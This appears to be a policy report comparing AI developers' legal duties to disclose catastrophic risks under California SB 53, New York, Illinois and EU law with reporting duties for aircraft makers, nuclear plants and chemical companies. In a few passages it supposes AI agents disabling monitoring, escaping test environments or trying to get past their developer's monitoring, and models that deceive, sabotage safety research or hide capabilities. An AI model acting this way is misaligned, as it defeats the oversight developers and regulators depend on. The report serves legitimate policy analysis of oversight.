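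Most of the incidents in the table left traces on other people's computers, which gave outsiders a chance to notice. An agent that disabled its monitoring and stayed inside the developer's network would leave traces only in the developer's logs. If a developer found in 2026 that an unreleased model could help make a chemical weapon, there may be no trace of that finding outside the company.

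## What happens if a developer's statements are false or incomplete?

In California, a frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even when it has nothing to report. A large developer that makes such a statement risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but one that stays silent does not break the ban. New York and Illinois will apply almost the same rule from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the Commission can fine a developer for giving officials incomplete as well as false answers.

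### Which statements the ban covers

The California Legislature's text of SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making false statements about whether they have carried out and followed their own safety frameworks.

The law does not define "statement" or limit the bans to official documents, so an interview or a blog post could violate them as easily as a report to Cal OES. The bans do limit what the statement must be about. A company that lied about how often its chatbot invents facts would not violate SB 53, because that is not a catastrophic risk. A lie about whether its agents can escape their test environment probably would, because the law lists evading the developer's control as one way a catastrophe could arise.

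SB 53 does not define "materially" either. In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it could influence someone's decision. Giving the wrong date for a weapons test would rarely be material under that standard, but claiming to have run a test that nobody ran would be.

Opinions are harder to judge. If a company writes that it considers a risk low, it is hard to prove that the risk is high. But the Attorney General could compare that statement with the company's internal assessment. If the staff had rated the risk as high, the company would have misreported its own view.

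### Honest mistakes

Neither ban applies to a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a spokeswoman tells a reporter that outside experts have tested whether a model could help with chemical weapons. She saw the test on a schedule and doesn't know that the company canceled it. She spoke in good faith, but a court might decide that it was unreasonable to describe a safety test without calling the testing team first. The engineers who canceled the test also knew the truth, and SB 53 leaves open whose good faith counts.

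The exception covers only false or misleading statements, so it does not excuse a large developer that fails to follow its framework or publishes a report without the required contents. A company that wrongly claimed to have followed its framework because it honestly misread it might therefore avoid a penalty for the claim but still owe one for the violation.

### Smaller developers

A frontier developer with $400 million in yearly revenue must obey the first ban but isn't covered by SB 53's penalty section, which applies only to large developers. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the penalties the same way.

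The ban still has some effect on smaller companies. SB 53 protects safety staff at any frontier developer when they report a violation to the Attorney General, so an employee who knows that a test never took place can report the false claim. If the company fires the employee and the case goes to court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway.

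SB 53 also leaves other laws in place. California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful or deceptive business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The Attorney General could try to use it against a smaller developer that lied about its safety tests.

### Three invented statements

Suppose a large developer has run ten tests on the model that could help make a chemical weapon. Nine were reassuring, but the tenth suggested that the model could guide an untrained person through making one.

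In the first version, the company releases the model and writes that an independent laboratory also tested it and found no danger, though no such test took place. The statement is false, material and about catastrophic risk, and if the person who wrote it knew the truth, the exception does not apply. The same sentence may have broken other rules, because the company's transparency report must describe how far outside evaluators took part, and its framework may have promised an outside test. SB 53 does not settle whether this would be one violation or three, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $3 million.

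In the second version, the company writes, "In nine tests, the model gave no useful help with chemical weapons." The statement is true, but readers would assume there was no tenth test. The ban also covers misleading statements, so the company has probably violated it. Its best defense would be a good reason for leaving out the tenth result, for example that the testers had loaded the wrong model.

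The company could instead have made a redaction under SB 53. Stating that it had withheld one result for public safety might be lawful.

In the third version, the company keeps the model for its own use and says nothing about the tenth test. It has not violated the ban, because it has made no statement. If a reporter asks, a spokesman can reply that the company does not discuss test results, but he cannot safely say that it has no concerns. The nuclear industry's duty to its regulator is stricter, because it covers completeness as well as accuracy.

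Omitting information violates SB 53 when another part of the law requires a document that includes it. If the company releases the model, its transparency report must summarize the results of the assessments it made under its framework. Leaving out the tenth test would probably make the report non-compliant, and the good-faith exception does not cover that omission. A smaller developer does not have to publish these results, so it could release the same model without disclosing them.

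SB 53 also has no express duty to correct a statement that was true when the company made it. If the tenth test took place a month after the company published an honest summary of the first nine, the company could leave the summary on its website, but it would take a risk by repeating the claim in an interview the day after the test.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and Illinois's SB 315 use California's wording for the bans and the exception, and they also penalize only large developers. Neither act lets members of the public sue over a false statement.

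New York's 2025 version banned companies from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The final law drops the word "omissions", but a document that leaves out something important is often misleading anyway, as in the nine-test example. The final law is tougher in two ways, because it covers statements outside official documents and does not require the state to prove that the company knew a statement was false.

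The Illinois ban starts a year before the state requires companies to have a safety framework. So in 2027, a false claim about following a framework would presumably be about the one the company wrote for California or New York. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. That should help researchers compare results across models, but it will not reveal tests a company left out.

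### Answers to the European Commission

The AI Act deals mainly with what developers tell officials. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks.

The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches of the Act. A startup with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million for a misleading answer, whereas a company of that size would owe nothing under California's SB 53.

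The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to specify what information officials want, set a deadline and state the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers. Specific questions make it much easier to prove that an answer is incomplete. For example, officials might ask for every case since January in which an agent left its test environment. If the company lists 12 but misses two because nobody checked one team's logs, it may have been negligent even though it did not lie.

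The same three statements would fare differently in the two places:

| What the developer does | In public in California | In an answer to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a test that nobody ran | Violation | Incorrect, so a fine is possible |
| Mentions only the nine reassuring tests | Probably a violation | Incomplete or misleading, so a fine is possible |
| Leaves out the bad result entirely | No violation unless a required document should include it | A fine is possible if the request covered it |

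It is less clear whether this provision covers reports a developer sends unprompted, such as incident reports. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as failure to answer a request, which suggests that it covers only answers to requests. But the Commission can also fine a developer for breaching its duty to report incidents, and a misleading incident report might breach that duty.

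Under procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July 2026, a company's reply to preliminary findings must also be correct and complete. If the Commission closes a case because of a misleading reply, it can reopen it. The time limit for imposing a fine can restart, but even then it generally runs out after ten years, not counting time spent in court. A misleading answer given in January 2027 could lead to a fine as late as January 2037.

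### The Midas Project's accusations

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company released in early February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

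OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

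If the framework really was ambiguous, OpenAI's claim to have followed it could have been honest and reasonable, which would help against a charge of making a false statement. But the central accusation is that OpenAI failed to follow the framework, and good faith is no defense to that. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

OpenAI had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. If that explanation changed the framework, the company also had to publish the new version and justify the change.

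The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, so the case depended on the Attorney General, whose office would not say whether it was investigating.

The group made a second accusation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement, because the company may have meant it at the time. But if the promise was part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it could lead to a penalty regardless of the company's intent.

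### The Attorney General and older laws

When California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

In the lawsuit that followed in November, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for someone who unreasonably endangers or disturbs the community.

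A state can make accusations like these without SB 53 by using general consumer law, which is not limited to catastrophic risk and can cost the company more. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation of the unfair competition law, 400 customers would be enough to reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million. As of 6 December 2026, no penalty under SB 53's bans on false statements has become public.

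Florida has no law like SB 53, but it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive practices. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. SB 53's bans mostly do not cover concealment.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Duball mentions reports that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully give the federal government materially false information, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. That crime could include lying to CAISI's testers.

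### Do such bans make companies say less?

A company can't be penalized for a misleading statement it never made, so its lawyers may advise it to publish as little as possible. The law firm Burgher Gray raised a related worry in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It warned that the state's 72-hour deadline would require companies to report an incident before they understood it, and that they might then be accused of inaccuracy. The firm saw no protection for early reports that a company made in good faith and later corrected.

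That criticism concerned the act before lawmakers rewrote it. The final version has the good-faith exception and lets developers amend their reports. A company that clearly separates what it knows from what it is still checking should face little legal risk.

The main reply to the broader objection is that large developers must publish frameworks and risk summaries anyway, and a company that leaves out a required result risks the same maximum penalty as one that lies about it. This is a good answer for required documents, but not for anything a company publishes by choice. OpenAI's account of the warning signs it missed before the Hugging Face breach went well beyond what any US law required, and a more cautious legal department might have blocked its publication.

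Companies can also make the required documents vaguer. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against its framework because the framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level of risk. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the accusation would have been much harder to make. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, says that SB 53 sets a low floor, since it mostly requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A company can promise less, but it has to publish the weaker plan and its reasons, so groups like the Midas Project can read them.

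## What must aviation, nuclear and chemical companies tell their regulators?

US law requires aircraft makers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies to report certain dangers to the government even if nobody has been hurt. Nuclear plant operators may have as little as one hour to report, aircraft makers have 24 hours, and chemical companies usually have 30 days. Companies in all three industries have been caught withholding or misstating what they knew, and the government accused DuPont of holding back one finding for about 20 years.

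### Aircraft defects within 24 hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and regulates aircraft manufacturers. Section 21.3 of its rules requires a manufacturer to report any failure, malfunction or defect that "it determines has resulted in" any of 13 listed occurrences (quoted by ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, 2023). These include an engine failure, a fire caused by faulty equipment, and a malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. The manufacturer must also report a defect in something it has already shipped if it determines that the defect *could* lead to one of these occurrences. A manufacturer that finds it has sold brackets made of the wrong alloy may therefore have to report them before any has broken.

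Under the deadline clause quoted by ARSA, the 24 hours start when the manufacturer makes its determination. FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* outlines a process in which the manufacturer investigates an event and decides whether it is reportable before submitting a report. The manufacturer can spend weeks on those steps before the 24 hours start.

In 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that a cockpit alert on the new 737 MAX worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air disagreed. Boeing concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to restore it in a later software update. It did not tell the FAA until about 13 months after the discovery, when a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had already crashed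 into the sea, killing 189 people. Investigators found that flight-control software had acted on a wrong reading from one of these sensors.

The FAA's acting head told Congress that he was not happy with the 13-month gap. But it is far from clear that Boeing broke the rule, because a company that has decided a defect is harmless has not made the determination that starts the reporting period.

### The disclosure duty of 2020

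MCAS, the software involved in the Lion Air crash, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had made it more powerful during development, and two of the company's technical pilots hid this from the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

Boeing admitted the deception in January 2021 and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and the victims' families. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge at the Justice Department's request, after Boeing had agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

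Congress had meanwhile passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It makes the FAA require certain safety-critical information from any company that has, or wants, a certificate for an airliner design. This includes:

- how a system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the flight path or airspeed without a pilot's command
- any failure that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
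- any handling problem that software has to correct before the aircraft meets the rules
- the company's own safety assessments of these systems

MCAS fits the description of an uncommanded system almost exactly. The company must also disclose any later discovery that would materially change what it told the FAA. Much of this duty does not depend on the company's opinion of the danger, so it is much harder to avoid than the duty in section 21.3. A manufacturer that believed MCAS was safe would still have to explain how it could fail.

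A company that knowingly breaks the duty risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Certification gives manufacturers a stronger reason to comply, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. A manufacturer that withheld a safety assessment could lose months of deliveries.

### Accidents and near misses

Airlines and other aircraft operators report to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They must notify it "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The incidents are listed in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, but operators must report most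 of the listed incidents even if they cause no injury or damage.

Airlines must report some near misses. These include collision-avoidance alerts that the crew had to obey to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft, and runway incursions that force another crew to act at once to avoid a collision. Other reporting rules require even less judgment. An airline must report a landing on a taxiway even if the taxiway was empty and everyone on board thought the landing went well.

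After an accident, the operator has 10 days to file a written report. For a listed incident, it files one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the wreckage and recordings, and keep its internal documents and memoranda about the event until the NTSB releases them.

The NTSB added six kinds of incident to the list in 2010. One was an engine failure that throws out debris other than through the exhaust. The NTSB added it because investigators had lost critical evidence when they were notified late of such failures, according to Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010). The law firm also warned operators not to assume that a report to the FAA satisfies their duty to the NTSB. The regulation's amendment history, current to 13 October 2026, shows no changes in 2025 or 2026.

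The NTSB is independent of the FAA and writes no safety rules, so it can criticize the regulator as freely as the airline. The board can also subpoena evidence. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports. This protection gives companies one less reason to be guarded with investigators, though others remain.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Investigators wanted to interview the workers who might have removed and refitted it, but two months later the NTSB's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not provided their names. Boeing supplied a list the same day. The duty to preserve evidence could not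 supply two other things investigators lacked. Boeing never found a record of the work, apparently because nobody had made one, and the cockpit voice recording was lost because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time.

Regulators can also receive near-miss reports and fail to act on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner there had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of those, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

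### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database.

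The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the person's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days
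- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years

NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, which shows that many people will report their own errors if they risk little by doing so. The figure doesn't measure how many errors they leave out.

Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programs that the FAA maintains for aviation workers. They also cite a study's estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. That share is high, but pilots have little reason to be embarrassed about reporting a bird strike. None of the voluntary programs exempts a manufacturer from section 21.3.

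### Nuclear events within hours

A nuclear plant reports by telephone first and in writing later. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for calling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and eCFR's *Licensee event report system* covers the written reports. The main events are:

| Deadline | What the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency, or an authorized departure from the license's technical limits |
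| 4 hours | A shutdown that those limits require; an unplanned automatic or manual trip of a running reactor; a safety-related event that the plant will announce to the press or report to another agency |
| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant; a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working; the transport of a contaminated person to a hospital |
| 60 days | A written report on most of the more significant events, and on some that need no call |

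The eight-hour group includes any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of equipment needed to shut the reactor down, cool it or contain radiation. An engineer might discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system has been faulty for months. The plant must call the NRC even if it never needed the system during that time, unless a working spare in the same system could have done the job.

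A nuclear plant need not report that its protection system tripped the reactor if the trip was part of the planned test sequence. If the reactor trips at a point in the test where nobody expected it to, the plant must report it.

Under the text of the rules, the hours run from the occurrence, so an operator cannot gain time by investigating first. For a hidden fault, the hours can in practice run only from its discovery, and the rules cover events from the three years before the discovery. While an event is still going on, the plant must also immediately report new information to the NRC, including "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", such as an unexplained fall in pressure.

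The written report must be clear enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants in general, but not this one, to understand the whole event. It covers the cause of each failure, if known, any human errors and the reasons for them, how staff discovered the problem, what the plant will do to prevent it from happening again, and any similar past events at the plant. It also names someone the NRC can call with questions. If the event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC can require more details in writing. The NRC normally publishes these reports, so other plants can check whether they have the same fault.

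### Defects in supplied parts

A reactor contains thousands of components that its operator did not make. Part 21 of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*) therefore requires suppliers, as well as operators, to report any defect in a safety-related part that *could* create a substantial safety hazard.

A supplier can take more than two months after discovering a defect to notify the NRC. "Discovery" happens when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem. The supplier then has up to 60 days to evaluate it, another five working days to inform a director or senior officer, and two more days to notify the NRC. If a pump maker's engineer finishes that document on Monday 1 March 2027, the company has until 30 April to evaluate the flaw, until 7 May to tell a director, and until 9 May to notify the NRC. The full written report is due by 6 June.

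These are outer limits, and the supplier must evaluate the problem "as soon as practicable". If the evaluation takes longer than 60 days, the NRC gets an interim report. The 60 days don't start until someone has written the problem down, even if staff are already discussing it.

Part 21 gives companies a long time to report, but it holds individuals liable if they don't. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and willful violations can be crimes. A supplier that cannot tell whether a flaw is dangerous must inform its customers within five working days so that they can find out. For 10 years, it must also keep a list of who bought the part, so that it knows whom to warn.

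### Complete, accurate and volunteered

The broadest nuclear duty is in section 50.9 of the NRC's rules, *Completeness and accuracy of information*. Any information that a company holding or seeking a reactor license gives the agency must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same applies to records that the rules require the company to keep. A plant that described nine good inspections and left out a bad tenth would violate this rule if the tenth was material.

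Under the other paragraph, a company must tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information as having a significant implication for public health, safety or security, even if no other rule requires a report. The duty isn't limited to a list of events, so it can cover dangers that the rules' writers didn't foresee.

It also has a large gap, because a company violates this paragraph only if it has identified the information as significant. An engineer's memo warning of a cracked pipe does not trigger the duty if the managers who read it honestly decide that the crack is minor. Managers who would rather not know might avoid forming a view. The NRC can still use the more specific rules, which do not depend on the company's opinion in the same way.

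### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the lids of certain reactors and asked their operators about past inspections. It wanted such plants inspected by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to keep its reactor running longer. The company gave the NRC reassuring accounts of its earlier inspections, which did not make clear that deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the lid from view. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002.

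Repair workers found the damage that March. Acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid, and only a lining about a centimeter thick had held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had given way, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, the agency's largest fine up to that time. In 2006 the company admitted that its staff had made false statements to the agency, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted an engineer and a manager of deceiving the NRC.

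Section 50.9 made the lie easier to punish but did not expose it. NRC inspectors were on site and the company was required to give complete answers, yet workers found the hole only because they had to repair the lid. The company also had a clear financial motive to lie, since an early shutdown would have meant buying replacement electricity for its customers.

### What the NRC is changing

The rules on what nuclear plants must report were under review long before the present administration. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports on events of little or no safety significance. In 2018 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the agency to remove the requirement for telephone notices of non-emergency events. The commissioners agreed in 2021 to consider changes, according to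 Sieracki's NRC slides, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, but insisted that the inspectors stationed at each plant must not take over gathering and checking the information. In June 2024 Furstenau, the agency's acting executive director, asked the commissioners in a paper with the same title to propose dropping some of the reporting criteria.

The petition had some merit. A plant must call the NRC within four hours about an environmental event it is reporting to another agency, so plants on the Florida coast have called about injured sea turtles. A duty officer who answers many such calls may give later calls less attention.

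In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The proposal that affects reporting came in September 2026. It aims, among other things, to update the reporting of non-emergency events, "clarify and update" the reporting of defects, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final rule is expected on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026), so the one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines still apply on 6 December 2026.

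The NRC has kept the duties themselves. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a new set of rules aimed mainly at advanced reactors. Part 53 has its own versions of the telephone notices (eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*) and of the duty to provide complete and accurate information (eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*). The NRC also extended Part 21 to suppliers of these plants at the same time.

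Recent and proposed changes may weaken the NRC's checks more than its reporting rules, and after Davis-Besse, weaker checks seem the more worrying of the two. In 2026 the commissioners approved changes that cut resources for routine safety inspections of large reactors by about 38%, and for security inspections by 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a separate July proposal that would let some companies use a new quality-assurance option, under which the NRC could drop its oversight of suppliers "where appropriate". Plants would still have to tell the NRC the truth, but inspectors would make fewer visits during which they might notice that a plant had not.

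### Chemical companies and their own test results

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This includes findings from the company's own laboratory. The company is exempt only if it actually knows that the EPA already has the information.

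A chemical company's duty to report a risk to the EPA can apply before there is proof of harm or anyone is ill. Finding tumors in rats in its own study can be enough, as can early results from a study that is still running. Under the EPA's guidance, the decision to report depends on how serious the harm would be and how likely it is, but not on the chemical's economic value. For effects as grave as cancer or birth defects, the guidance requires little evidence that people have been exposed. US law imposes no such duty on AI developers for their test results.

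"Immediately" means within 30 calendar days. Guidance from 2003 set this limit, replacing one of 15 working days. But if a chemical escapes and creates an emergency, the company must report it at once.

The EPA treats a company as having the information as soon as any officer or employee who can appreciate its significance has it. If a company toxicologist sees the tumors on 1 March, the report is due by 31 March, even if the committee that reviews such findings does not meet until April. If an aircraft maker were waiting for such a committee to meet, its 24-hour reporting period would not have started. Because the test is what the information reasonably supports, the EPA can disagree with a company that sincerely believes the tumors mean nothing.

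Section 8(e) does not require a company to run tests, however, so a company that suspects a problem can comply without investigating further. Another part of the act lets the EPA order tests, but the agency has to know enough about a chemical to justify the order.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, after learning of a study that suggested PFOA caused birth defects in rats, the company tested the blood of women who worked at the plant. The tests showed that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus. In the 1980s DuPont also found the chemical in local drinking water, and by 1991 it knew that the level was higher than its own guideline for the community.

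DuPont did not report the 1981 result to the EPA. The agency learned of it in 2001 from Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont for a farmer whose cattle were dying. The EPA brought its case in 2004. DuPont maintained that it had met its obligations, and its argument had some basis, because finding a chemical in a baby's blood does not show that it harmed the baby. The EPA thought the chemical's transfer from mother to baby, together with the animal studies, was enough to require a report.

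DuPont settled with the EPA in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million and promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. The act then allowed penalties of $25,000 a day, so failing to report a single finding for 20 years could in theory have cost more than $180 million, although a five-year time limit on federal civil penalties might have cut that sharply.

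Private lawsuits cost far more. A scientific panel set up under an earlier settlement linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims, roughly 40 times the EPA settlement. A lawsuit had also brought the 1981 result to light.

### The amnesty of the 1990s

By 1991 the EPA suspected that many companies had unreported studies in their files. It offered them a deal, the Compliance Audit Program, instead of investigating them one at a time. A company that signed up would search its own records and hand over anything it should have reported under section 8(e). It would pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for most others, up to $1 million per company.

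At $6,000 a study, a company reached the limit with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that. A company with 500 doubtful studies in its archive therefore had every reason to send them all, since any it kept back would still expose it to the ordinary daily penalties.

More than 100 companies joined, and by 1996 the EPA had received over 10,000 studies and reports. The companies paid about $22 million in total, or roughly $2,000 an item. They probably included some items only because doing so cost nothing, so the 10,000 items were not necessarily all violations. Even so, within a few years the EPA received a large amount of information about chemical hazards that a legal duty to report, in force since 1977 and backed by daily fines, had failed to produce.

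The bargain worked because companies feared the alternative. It would not work as a standing offer, because a company that expected another amnesty could safely wait for it. The bargain also didn't bring in everything. DuPont kept its 1981 blood results in its files throughout the program and for five years afterward.

In 2006, 3M, which had made PFOA and sold it to DuPont, paid about $1.5 million over 244 alleged violations of the act, including late reports of substantial risk. The company had disclosed them after auditing itself. It paid an average of about $6,000 for each, close to what the old program charged.

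### Notices that nobody read

Congress overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 but left section 8(e) in place. The main change to chemical reporting in 2025 concerned a separate rule about PFAS, the large family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. The 2023 rule requires companies that have made or imported any PFAS since 2011 to report what they know about the chemicals' uses and hazards. In November 2025 the EPA proposed to exempt several groups, including importers of finished goods and companies that make PFAS only for research.

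Between January 2019 and November 2021, companies sent the EPA more than 1,200 substantial-risk notices, and the agency published one. Staff told reporters that most of the notices had not reached the databases that the agency's risk assessors used, so the scientists assessing a chemical might never have seen a dangerous result that a company had reported as the law required. The EPA blamed a lack of resources and began publishing the notices again in early 2022.

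## Where does AI law demand less candor than those industries face?

AI law demands the least candor about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A chemical company must report an alarming result from its own laboratory, and a nuclear plant must report a broken safety system even if it never needed that system. An AI developer that discovers a similar danger in an unreleased model can usually keep the finding private. AI companies must disclose more in a few respects, mainly because the state laws require them to publish their safety plans.

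### Nine features compared

The table pairs each older duty with the closest AI rule. The EU's Code of Practice applies only to companies that have signed it.

| Feature | Aviation, nuclear power or chemicals | Nearest AI rule | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of danger triggers a report | Chemicals: yes, even if nobody is ill | EU Code's model report | Reports on models that companies never release |
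| Near misses | Airlines and nuclear plants must report listed kinds | Federal channel of October 2026 | Any obligation to use it |
| Training, testing and internal use | Chemicals: the duty covers the company's own laboratory | California's internal-use summaries | Minimum standards for the assessments, and reports of most events |
| Test results before release | Aircraft: safety assessments go to the FAA before it certifies a design | EU Code's model report | Time for officials to read it before the launch |
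| Volunteering significant information and keeping it complete | Nuclear: both | EU fines for incomplete answers | A general duty to speak before officials ask |
| Independent investigation | Aviation: the NTSB | EU AI Office's power to examine models | A body that must investigate |
| Preserving records | Aviation: wreckage, recordings and memoranda | EU Code: five years | A binding rule on agents' logs |
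| Protection for early reporters | Aviation: limited immunity for people who report to NASA | Federal advice of November 2026 | Protection from states and private lawsuits |
| Sharing lessons | Nuclear: the NRC normally publishes plants' written reports | Yearly state reports, from 2027 | Enough detail for other companies to act on |

Serious harm is rare in most industries, so rules that require reporting only after serious harm produce few reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. The proportions may differ for AI incidents, but none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone.

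The federal channel is the only one of these AI rules designed for near misses. Hoefer expects that reports could show which control failures keep recurring and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. But the law doesn't require companies to report, so the reports may come mostly from those with the least to hide.

California requires companies to submit summaries of the risks they have assessed from using their models internally, but they don't have to report events in these summaries. If an agent spends a weekend trying to get past its developer's monitoring and fails, the company has to include the attempt in its next summary only if its risk assessment covers it.

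No outside body has to investigate an AI incident. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, and the Illinois auditors will not have to look at incidents. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

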